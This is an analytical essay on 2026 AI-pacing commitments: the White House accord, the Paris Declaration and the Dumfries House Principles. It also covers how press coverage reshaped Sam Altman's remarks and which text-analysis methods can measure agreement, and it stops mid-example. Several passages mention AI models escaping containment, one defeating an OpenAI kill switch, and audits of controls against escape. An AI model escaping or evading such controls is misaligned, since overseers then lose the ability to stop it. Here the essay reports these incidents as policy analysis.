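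The seven signers were Trump, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use. Of the four leaders whose posts started the talk of consensus, only Amodei and Musk signed. Altman was giving a keynote at an OpenAI event that day. The accord is therefore evidence of what OpenAI and Google would accept as companies, but only indirect evidence of what Altman and Hassabis think.

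The signatories agree that each company will put four layers of controls and audits in place. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
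2. An internal team makes sure that these controls are working as intended and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Three of the four layers exist to check the controls in the first, so the accord is only as demanding as those controls. The signatories name areas to monitor but don't say what level of capability counts as dangerous or what a company must do when a model reaches it. An auditor who asks whether a control works "as intended" is judging it by the company's own intentions. Suppose a company's only control against models escaping is an automatic email to a manager. If the email arrives every time, the control works as intended, and an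 auditor who goes strictly by the accord would have to pass it.

The outside check is also weaker than what Anthropic and OpenAI had offered. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have offices, badges and a right to publish. Under the accord, companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026). In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about a "giant loophole" in the deal, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. The question is reasonable, though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

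The signatories don't address pace in any of the four layers, or in the rest of the wording given in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). In that wording, they agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and accept that it may one day make sense to turn these steps into law. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." A company could double the speed of its research and still comply fully. The accord might slow a company only through the duty to fix problems, if the company found one so serious that it had to stop training to deal with it, and the company itself would decide whether stopping was necessary.

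### Both texts against the seven points

| Point of comparison | Employee statement, July | White House accord, September |
|---|---|---|
| What slows? | Nothing yet; the tools would make it possible to slow automated AI development | No answer |
| By how much? | No answer | No answer |
| What triggers it? | No answer, though the worry is capability outrunning control | No answer |
| Who else must act? | The US government, with other countries | Nobody; each company is responsible for its own technology |
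| Who decides? | No answer | Each company, with a committee of its board |
| How do others check? | With tools that don't exist yet | An external auditor checks safety controls, but not speed |
| What ends it? | No answer | No answer |

The employees wrote about pace but committed no company to anything. The commitments that the executives made on behalf of their companies don't mention pace. Combining the two as "1,171 employees and six companies back slower AI" is therefore inaccurate, because neither group signed that position.

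By signing the accord, Musk agreed to an external auditor. Seventeen days earlier he had said "Dario is right," which left open whether he would accept any particular measure. The auditor would check safety controls, though, and Musk has still not said how he would check a slowdown.

The executives who signed the accord described it differently. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Amodei also called it a start, but added that how to address the risks "is still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Huang said that developers were "moving together as one" and that innovation and safety don't conflict. If he is right, there is little reason to slow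 down. Altman had written two weeks earlier that safety work involves real trade-offs and that OpenAI should therefore accept a slower pace. Both companies could sign the accord because it doesn't require them to agree on whether safety and innovation conflict.

### Why more signatures can mean less content

Suppose each possible signatory has a set of clauses it would accept. A text that n of them all sign can contain only clauses that belong to every set, so if T is the text and A₁ to Aₙ are the sets,

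T ⊆ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

Adding a signatory can reduce what a joint statement commits developers to or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. Suppose one firm would accept outside audits, published findings and a waiting period before it uses new models in research. A second would accept audits and publication, and a third only audits. The first two can sign a text that requires audits and publication. To add the third firm, they have to drop publication. Adding a fourth firm that accepts audits and publication would then require no further cuts. The content of a joint text therefore depends more on the least willing signatory than on the number of signatories.

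The accord has no clause on pace, but this doesn't prove that the six companies disagree about pacing, or that they agree. An omission from a joint text means at most that somebody wouldn't accept the clause, and it doesn't show who. Trump also signed the accord, and he had rejected a slowdown earlier in the month. Perhaps all six companies would have accepted a clause on pace and he wouldn't, perhaps Nvidia wouldn't, or perhaps nobody proposed one.

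On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which Government.nl published in full. The signatories commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, under those authorities' oversight. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format. Developers promise to build in fail-safes that let them restrict, pause or shut down their own models, even while a model is in training or only employees are using it.

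These commitments go well beyond the accord, but fewer of the big American developers accepted them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the declaration, but Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company aren't on the list, and neither is the US government. The declaration has eighteen signatories to the accord's seven, but its coverage is narrower where it matters most for pacing, because four of the six companies that signed the accord in Washington are missing.

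Its signatories still qualified their commitments. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with existing arrangements. The shutdown clause requires a company to be able to stop a model but doesn't specify when to do so, which makes it closer to an emergency measure than a limit on the pace of development. The requirement matters, though, because TechSpot had reported that an OpenAI kill switch failed when a model escaped containment.

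Google and Nvidia did sign another text within a month. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for "responsible development" that grew out of a meeting King Charles III held in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit, drafted them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed. The foundation says the commitments create "a human-centred approach", a phrase that hardly any company would refuse. This fits the idea that broader wording attracts more signatories, but there are only three texts, and the pattern could have other explanations. The hosts in Paris may not have invited everyone, and an American company might accept a king's invitation but avoid a declaration that puts it under foreign regulators.

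The clauses a firm will accept can depend on who else signs. When a firm will promise to slow down only if its rivals do, adding signatories can make a stronger statement possible. Firms can agree to audits without a particular rival, because one company's audits are useful whatever the others do. But most firms would accept a limit on the speed of development only if nearly all the others did. Negotiators who want such a limit therefore can't settle for a small group of willing firms, and if they bring in unwilling ones, they may have to drop the clause.

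### Can a weak text lead to a stronger one?

Schulman writes in his comment on the July statement that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", a reason for signing that has little to do with how much the text requires. Something is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

People may act differently when they know not only a fact but also that everyone else knows it. Suppose two firms are in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it were confident that the other would. A regulator visits the head of each firm privately and tells her that the other is willing. Both now know this, but neither knows that the other was told. Each may worry that her rival is still in doubt and will race as a precaution, so each races too. If the regulator tells them together, this worry disappears,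 although neither has learned anything more about what the other wants. A public list of signatures has the same effect as telling them together.

The July statement made only a modest point common knowledge, which Schulman calls "the *possible* need" for ways to coordinate. No signatory had said what would make their own company slow down. But after July, the heads of research at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each knew that the others were worried enough to sign in public, and that the others knew the same about them. That makes it easier to propose a plan to a rival without looking weak or naive.

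Some of what Schulman wanted has since happened. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit evaluators without waiting for a law, and by October the industry was discussing three proposals for shared rules. The order of events fits his argument, but it's impossible to separate the effect of the statement from that of the attack on Hugging Face, which happened the same month. But by early October Trump had rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). An international effort could begin among allies, but the employees wanted one because of competition between countries, and China is the main competitor.

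The accord is a harder test, because its weak text might have replaced a stronger one. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility" thanks to the president's leadership, as if the job were finished. Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, described it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation but said other questions remained unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" would reduce the risks, and the accord contains none of these.

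Two months later, on 3 December, the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the accord's first deadlines. Each company must have its internal team and external auditor in place by 31 December, Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, though there is still no penalty for being late. The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. According to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the deadline for minimum standards is 31 January.

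The deadlines for teams and auditors only put dates on what the companies had already promised. The minimum standards could matter more. If all six companies have to meet the same minimum, an auditor will no longer have to judge a company's controls solely by what that company intended, and the automatic email might fail the audit. This gives defenders of thin texts some evidence for their view. Amodei, at least, did not treat the accord as a substitute for legislation, since he published his five principles for a law three days before the task force met.

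But the new terms build on the accord's existing subjects, which don't include speed. An auditor hired to test a company's safety controls would need much wider access, including to its research plans and its use of computing power, to tell whether the company had slowed down.

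## What can go wrong in reading a position from an interview, essay or post?

People who sign a joint text at least accept the same wording. But most of what AI leaders think about pacing has reached the public through interviews, essays, posts and leaked remarks, often with a reporter choosing which words to quote. Between mid-August and mid-September 2026, for example, Sam Altman talked about slowing down to TIME, to his own employees and to Fortune. He never quite said he was arranging a pact to slow AI, but by the end a reader could easily believe he was.

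### Four weeks of remarks

In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, published by TIME on 18 August, Heath (2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some frontier training and moving resources to safety. The article opens with a remark Altman made the week before: "I think it is a good time to slow down." Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development* reproduces that opening. In it, Heath explains that Altman was describing his own company's decision, but doesn't include the question he had asked Altman. OpenAI announced the decision the same day the article appeared. Altman was therefore explaining a company announcement to a general audience, and he did not say in this remark what other companies should do.

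The decision was also narrower than TIME's headline suggests. According to The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control*, OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding its largest planned run while smaller tests went ahead. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as pausing "some model work". Fortune's headline, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), leaves out "some", and by September Reuters was writing that OpenAI had paused "much of its model development".

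Altman also told Heath, "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum." ThePrint shortened this to "AI safety more important than momentum" in the headline of *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026), but kept the quotation marks. The article gave the full sentence, but someone who read only the headline would miss that Altman was stating a principle for every company, including his rivals.

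The OpenAI staff meeting took place in the week of 7 September. Bloomberg reported on it from anonymous sources, and many readers learned of it through summaries of Bloomberg's report. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), for example, posted Reuters' summary, which said OpenAI "could pace development alongside other AI labs, but some may not agree". The summary doesn't quote Altman directly or mention whether he was answering a question. His audience may have wanted reassurance, since Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that week and Coxon's warning drew more than 150 million views, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*.

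On Friday 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, interviewed Altman for her podcast. She asked why he didn't get in a room with Amodei, Musk and Hassabis and come up with a plan to address the safety issues. "I think that will happen," he said. He repeated this but wouldn't "pre-announce private discussions", which he thought the group should share at some point.

Oreskovic (2026) reported the exchange the next day in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*. His full headline describes a pact "to address safety risks", which is close to what Shontell had asked about, but his first sentence says the companies may be close to announcing "a pact to slow AI development". Two days later, Shontell (2026) wrote in her newsletter, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell*, that Altman had "alluded to a pact he's making with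 industry peers to slow down". Neither the question nor the answer, as Oreskovic gives them, mentions slowing down. Fortune had some basis for the inference, because Altman said elsewhere in the interview that safety work had to catch up before capabilities went much further, but Fortune connected the two remarks itself.

### Could, should and will

What a speaker is claiming depends on whether they say "could", "should" or "will". "We could slow down" means that slowing down is possible, and "we're open to slowing down" means that the speaker hasn't ruled it out. "We should slow down" means that the speaker thinks it would be right, but people often don't do what they think is right. "We will slow down" is either a prediction or a promise, and others can hold the speaker to it only if it is a promise.

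Within a day, some news reports had made the staff-meeting remarks sound stronger. Free Press Journal stayed close to Reuters, writing that OpenAI "could potentially" pace its development. The News International's *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (2026) reported a preference, saying that OpenAI "would ideally look to coordinate" with other labs, and called this a "strategic pivot". Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, wrote that Altman "wants rival frontier labs to follow suit" and called the subject a "voluntary safety pause". An analyst relying on Siddiqui would record a wish for an industry-wide pause, although Reuters had reported pacing only as an option.

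"Will" needs the most care because it can express either a prediction or a promise. When Altman said "I think that will happen", he was predicting that four leaders would meet, and "I think" weakened the prediction. If they never met, he would have been wrong but would not have broken a promise. The next day he did make a promise, writing that OpenAI "will do the same" as Anthropic about evaluators, and he would have broken it if OpenAI kept them out.

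A paraphrase can also change a position by changing one small word. Altman told Shontell that he didn't think "we" could "push much further on capabilities without making more progress" on alignment and monitoring. Oreskovic paraphrased this as saying that more safety work was needed before progressing *any* further. That would mean the company has to stop now, whereas "much further" leaves it some room to continue.

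Fortune's editors summarized the same view in two ways in *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an edited transcript published on 15 September. According to the introduction, OpenAI "must be willing to pause" until it can make a convincing safety case, but according to the list of topics below it, OpenAI "should not train or deploy models" unless it can make one. A company without a safety case could satisfy the introduction by being prepared to pause, even if it never did, but it would have to stop training to satisfy the list.

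### Conditions lost and conditions added

Slashdot's headline says only that Altman is considering slowing down, but the summary below it describes OpenAI slowing down alongside other labs. Free Press Journal's headline mentions rivals but says Altman hopes they "will follow", which implies that OpenAI would slow down before them rather than at the same time. In Granovetter's threshold model, that difference can determine whether any company slows down.

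In August, Axios opened an article with Anthropic insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it "didn't need to slow down". The opening left out a condition. Further down, Axios reports that Anthropic had said it would not have to pause its most capable models *if* it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic was rejecting only a pause, and a company can do that and still favour a slower pace. A reader who remembers only the opening will think that Amodei reversed himself completely four weeks later.

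Readers can also add a condition that the speaker never stated. In 1971 the linguists Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky pointed out that people who hear "I'll give you five dollars if you mow the lawn" usually conclude that they will get nothing if they don't mow it, though the speaker hasn't said so. Likewise, readers can easily misread "OpenAI could pace alongside other labs" as "OpenAI will pace *only* if other labs do".

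Altman's earlier statements count against that reading. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, he posted that the whole field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards but that OpenAI would act unilaterally in the meantime. Nobody reported him withdrawing or repeating this at the staff meeting, so it is unknown whether he would have slowed OpenAI further that week if his rivals had not slowed down too.

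### What the question puts into the answer

Altman's answer, "I think that will happen," can't be understood without Shontell's question, because "that" refers to what she had just asked about. She asked about a meeting and a plan together, so he could have been predicting either. She also chose the participants and the subject. If she had asked whether the four companies would agree to slow down, he might have answered differently.

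The wording of a question can also make it hard to say no. If someone is asked "Why don't you talk to your rivals about safety?" a few days after a former employee accused his company of gambling with people's lives, he can hardly say he won't, because he would have to defend his refusal. If he says he will, that is weaker evidence of his position than the same words volunteered in an essay.

An interviewer's question may also set the conditions for an answer. In Davos, Hassabis expressed support for a pause in response to a reporter who supposed that everyone else would pause too. Quoting him without that condition makes him look much more willing to stop. But a hypothetical question can draw out information that a leader would not volunteer. Shontell asked Altman what he would do if he realized AI could not be built safely, and he said he would have no trouble standing up to investors if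 he needed to pause or stop altogether. His answer covers an extreme scenario, but not the more likely one in which the evidence is mixed and OpenAI's own researchers disagree about whether a pause is necessary.

### Who is "we"?

In an interview with Axios on 2 September, between the TIME article and the staff meeting, Altman used "we" in several senses. When he said "we have much, much, much more capable models coming soon", he meant OpenAI. When he said "we are just sailing in unknown waters", he probably meant the AI industry, or everyone. In his remark about pace, the meaning of "we" is somewhere between these. He suspected that from now on "we are going to be paced by" how quickly "we" made progress on alignment and safety.

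Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) took this to mean that "companies like his will have to slow releases". That is a reasonable reading, but Axios added the other companies and the word "releases". If "we" means OpenAI, Altman was forecasting something he largely controls, so the remark is close to a statement of policy. If "we" means the industry, he was also forecasting his rivals' behaviour, which he can't control. Replacing "we" with "OpenAI" and then "the industry" will often show which the speaker meant. Here both make sense, so an analyst should record both.

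Readers can also mistake an employee's "we" for the company's position. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He was confirming what many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI think, but his own estimate of the risk, more than 10% within a decade, is not a company forecast. In Anthropic's much milder official comment that week, a spokesperson said the company was interested in working with the industry on the pace of *releasing* new AI tools. Two days later Amodei called for slower improvement in the models themselves, which is a different action.

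Axios made the opposite mistake in August by crediting companies with their employees' views. It wrote that "all the frontier AI companies" had joined forces to sign the July letter, but individual employees had signed it. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* misreported what the letter asked for. It described industry leaders "joining calls for a pause", although its next sentence quoted the signatories' request for tools.

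### Statements from different days

Fortune interviewed Altman the day before Amodei published his essay. Oreskovic's article came out an hour after the essay, and in it Amodei's plan directly follows Altman's prediction of joint action. Oreskovic gives the day of each statement, but a hurried reader could conclude that Altman had predicted that Amodei's plan would be adopted, when the plan was not yet public at the time Altman spoke.

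Publication dates can mislead too. The Deep View quoted Altman's sentence about momentum on 18 August, in its coverage of the announcement. On 27 August, the day after TIME published a longer feature, *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026), ThePrint attributed the same sentence to an interview "this week". An analyst who dated statements by press coverage might think Altman had made the point twice. Similarly, The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* describes two Axios interviews as four days apart, though both took place around the same summit in North Carolina. In one, Altman called the coming models "sobering for everybody", and in the other he said there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web rightly notes that the statements don't quite contradict each other, since one is about risk and the other about business opportunities.

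Sometimes a writer combines two people's statements and attributes the result to one of them. Shontell's newsletter mentions an Anthropic researcher who predicted a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone *by 2030*. Hubinger had given that probability for the next decade, while Coxon had written that people building AI thought it could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Unless Coxon also gave a figure, the newsletter has probably combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

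Several articles can also come from one interview, in which case they are only one piece of evidence about what the speaker thinks. Fortune published at least five articles based on Shontell's hour-long interview with Altman. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) presents the interview as being about catastrophe, while *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) presents it as being about OpenAI's plan to sell shares. Ma quotes Altman as calling this an "ill-advised moment" to go public, while Shontell's newsletter quotes "ill-timed". Altman may have used both phrases, or someone may have edited one of the quotes.

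### What praise for an essay implies

People often mean more than they literally say. In "Logic and Conversation", a lecture he gave in 1967 and published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out the rest. He argued that people in a conversation normally assume that everyone is cooperating. They expect one another to give as much information as the purpose requires, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, to be relevant and to be clear. In one of his examples, a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said the garage is open, but her reply would be unhelpful if she thought it was closed, so the driver infers that it's probably open. Grice called this kind of inference a *conversational implicature*.

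A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradicting herself. The passer-by could add, "but it may be closed". When Musk wrote "Dario is right", he could likewise have added, "but I would never give outside evaluators an office in my company." That would have surprised people, but it wouldn't have been a contradiction, so Musk didn't literally say that he supports embedded evaluators.

Another of Grice's examples suggests that Musk's silence about evaluators implies neither that he accepts them nor that he rejects them. In the example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who is applying for a job in philosophy, and mentions only the pupil's excellent English and regular attendance. Readers infer that the pupil is bad at philosophy, because they expect a reference to cover it and the teacher must know how good the pupil is. Nobody expects a three-word post to assess each part of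 a long essay, so readers can't draw a similar inference from what Musk left out. Hassabis said that the details needed work, which cancels any suggestion that he accepted every step.

Someone who praises an essay may not accept its whole plan. Suppose a reader generously assumes that, for each of the three steps in Amodei's essay, there is an 80% chance that someone who praised the essay supports that step. If support for each step is independent of support for the others, the chance that the person supports all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. That chance rises to 80% if people who reject one step always reject the other two, and falls to 40% if nobody rejects more than one.

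Grice's theory also explains why changing "could" to "will" loses information. A speaker who is ready to say "will" would normally say it, so "could" implies that he isn't ready. This argument is less certain for the staff meeting, because a reporter may have chosen the word "could".

Grice also allowed for speakers who openly decline to tell others all they want to know, for instance by saying that their lips are sealed. Altman did this when he refused to pre-announce private discussions, so listeners can't infer from his lack of detail that he had none to give. He also had a legal reason for caution. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether organizing an industry-wide slowdown would break antitrust law.

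### Essays, interviews and posts

Amodei's September essay runs to nearly 4,000 words, by Cheng's count. He had time to choose each one, so it's fair to ask why he wrote "unchecked progress" instead of "progress". But an essayist also chooses which questions to answer. Amodei could describe three steps in detail without saying how long Anthropic would slow down if nobody joined it, and no reader could interrupt to ask.

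In an interview, the interviewer chooses the questions and can follow up on a vague answer, but the speaker improvises the phrasing. Altman's comment about pushing "much further" includes a "you know", and he said "I think I think that will happen" when he repeated his prediction. An analyst should keep the word "much", because he said it, but shouldn't infer OpenAI's policy from it unless he uses a similar qualification in writing.

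Posts are short and often reactive. They quickly show which side the writer wants to be seen on, but they usually leave out conditions. Some still contain firm commitments, as Altman's post about evaluators did. Leaked remarks to employees are harder to interpret. A chief executive may be franker with staff than with reporters, or may be trying to keep staff from resigning. The sources who leak the remarks also choose which ones the public hears.

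When an essay and an interview conflict on a point of policy, the essay is usually the better guide, unless it is much older. An interview is more useful for circumstances the essay leaves out. Altman's 14 September written explanation of pacing therefore counts for more than his answer to Shontell three days earlier, though we can't tell from either whether he was sincere.

### Reports of agreement and reports of its limits

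On 19 August, Axios wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "publicly diverging" on how to manage safety risks. On 14 September, Cheng described a rare moment of agreement between competing labs. Both can be right, because Axios was comparing what the companies were doing, and only OpenAI had paused any training, while Cheng was comparing what the leaders recommended. Reporters who switch from comparing actions to comparing recommendations can find sudden agreement even if no company has changed its plans.

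Axios also noted that neither company "is stopping" and called "pacing" an anodyne term the companies had settled on. It quoted Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as saying that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment inside a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had argued that pacing meant labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. Labs could accept her definition and still disagree about a good deal, since each could set its own standard.

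Cheng's headline ends with the question of whether the move is "really a turning point". But his outlet, TheWrap, presented the slowdown as a fact in the title it supplied to web browsers and search engines, "Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Slowing Down AI Progress". Oreskovic opens with a possible pact and acknowledges further down that it isn't clear whether a pause would mean a complete moratorium on certain work or a slowdown, or how anyone would monitor the participants. People who read only the top of his article miss these reasons for doubting the pact.

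### A procedure for reading a statement

1. Find the fullest version. A recording is better than an edited transcript, which is better than an article, which is better than another outlet's summary of it. If only a summary exists, note that the wording may not be the speaker's.
2. Record when the speaker said it, as well as when it was published. Record the audience, the question, and whether the speaker was speaking personally or for an organization.
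3. Copy the sentence with its modal verbs, its conditions and words such as "some" and "much". If "we" could mean more than one group, write down each possibility.
4. Look for the speaker's latest statement on the same point. A later statement replaces an earlier one only where the two overlap. On 30 November, Altman called for limits on superintelligence but also wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Landymore's headline kept the worry and left out the imperative. Neither remark withdrew his September promise to admit evaluators.
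5. Compare the statement with the seven points of comparison, and write "unstated" wherever the speaker gave no answer, however obvious the answer may seem.

Applied to "I think that will happen", the procedure fills in only one of the seven points. The answer to "Who else must act?" is "implied", because the other companies come from Shontell's question. The speaker doesn't say what would slow, by how much, what would trigger the slowdown, who would decide, how others would check or what would end it.

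## Can text analysis measure agreement between leaders?

Two careful readers can fill in the seven points differently for the same remark. By 16 September 2026 the Associated Press had run one story about a "consensus" among AI leaders and another headlined *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026). Political scientists have long had this problem with political parties, and have developed several ways to work out a party's position from its texts without relying on one person's impression. The methods that use human readers transfer fairly well to a handful of executives, but those that count words mostly don't.

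### Coding by hand

The Manifesto Project uses trained readers, called coders, to compare party manifestos across dozens of countries. A coder splits a manifesto into "quasi-sentences", each making a single claim, and assigns each to one of 56 categories, such as "Military: Positive" or "Welfare State Expansion". A party's left-right score is the percentage of its quasi-sentences in a set of right-wing categories minus the percentage in a set of left-wing ones. In his lecture slides *Day 3*, Benoit (2011) calls human decision-making the central feature of this kind of coding.

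Splitting a text into single claims works well for statements about pacing. Suppose a leader writes that companies should wait 60 days before using a new model in research, and that an agency should be able to extend the wait. That sentence answers three of the seven questions: what slows, by how much and who decides. A coder who gave the whole sentence one code would record only one of those answers.

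The percentages are less useful for pacing because they measure how much space a party gives each subject, which makes sense for manifestos of similar length and purpose. Amodei's September essay is more than a thousand times as long as Musk's reply, "Dario is right." That reply is a single quasi-sentence, so 100% of Musk's text endorses Amodei. For pacing, a coder should record what answer a leader gave to each question, however briefly.

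Human coders also make mistakes. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder Reliability and Misclassification in the Human Coding of Party Manifestos*, pointed out that nearly every manifesto in the project's data was coded only once, by one person. They asked trained coders to code test passages, then compared the results with one another and with the project's "gold standard" answers. They found that misclassification was serious, systematic and large enough to affect the left-right scores, and recommended a much simpler set of categories. That is encouraging for a scheme with seven questions, as long as each has only a few possible answers.

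### Checking coders against each other

Two coders will agree on some claims by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the proportion of claims on which the coders agree and pₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

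Suppose two coders read 100 claims and decide whether each one says who else must act.

| | Coder B: stated | Coder B: unstated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: stated | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: unstated | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 claims, so pₒ is 0.90. Each chooses "stated" for 10% of claims, so by chance they would both choose it for 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and both choose "unstated" for 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. That makes pₑ 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. Kappa is much lower than the 90% agreement because most of that agreement is on "unstated", and the coders agree on only 5 of the 15 claims that at least one of them marks "stated". Most sentences by AI leaders don't answer any given question about pacing, so a study that reports only the percentage of agreement will make its coding look more reliable than it is.

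A high kappa can also mislead. In *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability*, Grimmer, King and Superti (2015) criticize the common practice of adjusting the coding rules until the coders agree often enough, then settling the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and show that it can severely bias the results. For example, a researcher could raise kappa by telling both coders to write "unstated" whenever they were in doubt, but the table would then lose real answers.

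In *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit, Conway and colleagues paid large numbers of non-experts online to read and code political texts, and got results comparable to those of experts. They add that expert coding is inherently hard to replicate. Someone who follows AI closely already has a view of what Altman or Musk wants, so a non-expert with clear instructions may code their statements better.

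### Counting words

Wordscores and Wordfish work without coders. *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data* (Laver, Benoit and Garry, 2003) introduced Wordscores and tested it on British, Irish and German parties. The analyst starts with reference texts whose positions are already known. Suppose one reference text strongly favours slowing AI and scores +1, and another strongly opposes it and scores −1. If "pace" makes up 8 of every 1,000 words in the first and 2 of every 1,000 in the second, there is an 80% chance that a reader who comes across the word in one of them is reading the first. The score for "pace" is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1), or 0.6. A new text's score is the average score of its words.

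A tutorial for quanteda, a software package for text analysis, takes its reference scores from a survey of experts on German parties in 2013 and uses them to estimate the parties' positions in 2017. No comparable survey scores AI executives on pacing, so the analyst would have to decide where some of the leaders stood before measuring the others.

Wordfish needs no reference texts. Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, used it to place German parties from 1990 to 2005. It assumes that

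expected count of word j in text i = exp(αᵢ + ψⱼ + βⱼωᵢ).

Here αᵢ adjusts for the length of the text and ψⱼ for how common the word is. ωᵢ is the text's position, and βⱼ is how strongly the word's frequency depends on that position. If β is 0.5 for "moratorium", a text at position 1 should contain the word about 65% more often than an equally long text at position 0. A computer finds the values that best fit all the counts at once.

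The analyst then has to work out what the positions mean, because the computer finds whatever contrast best explains the word counts. That can be left against right in German manifestos, but for AI leaders it might well be long essays against short posts, or Anthropic's product names against OpenAI's. *Wordkrill* (2025) extends Wordfish to several dimensions but still derives them from word frequencies.

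Both methods assume that people with different positions use different words. The manual for Lowe's *austin*, a software package that runs both, says they depend on "some heroic assumptions about language generation", including that each word appears independently of the others once position is taken into account. These assumptions are more reasonable for parties than for AI leaders, because parties choose their own vocabulary and publish long texts for the same election. *Estimating policy positions using political texts* (Klemmensen, Hobolt and Hansen, 2007) evaluated Wordscores on six decades of Danish manifestos and government speeches, whereas most of what AI leaders have said about pacing comes from a single autumn.

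In September, Altman adopted Amodei's phrase within hours. Both methods would place him closer to Amodei because of this, whatever he meant by the phrase. They would also give "pace" the same score in "We must pace the frontier" and "We must never pace the frontier", and a single "never" hardly changes the average of a 1,000-word text. Word counts therefore measure shared wording, which an analyst of pacing needs to distinguish from agreement.

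Däubler and Benoit applied a model like Wordfish to party manifestos, using counts of the Manifesto Project's hand-coded categories instead of words. Borrowed vocabulary matters less with this method, because a person has already decided what each sentence claims. But a statistical model needs many texts, and a table of five leaders and seven questions is small enough to read without one.

### Embeddings and the missing condition

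An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands of them, that a neural network assigns to a passage so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Analysts usually compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.

The formula also works on plain word counts, which makes it possible to follow an example by hand. Take these three sentences:

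1. We will slow down if tests find danger and our rivals slow down.
2. We will slow down if tests find danger or our rivals slow down.
3. A failed evaluation, with competitors easing off too, would make us do likewise.

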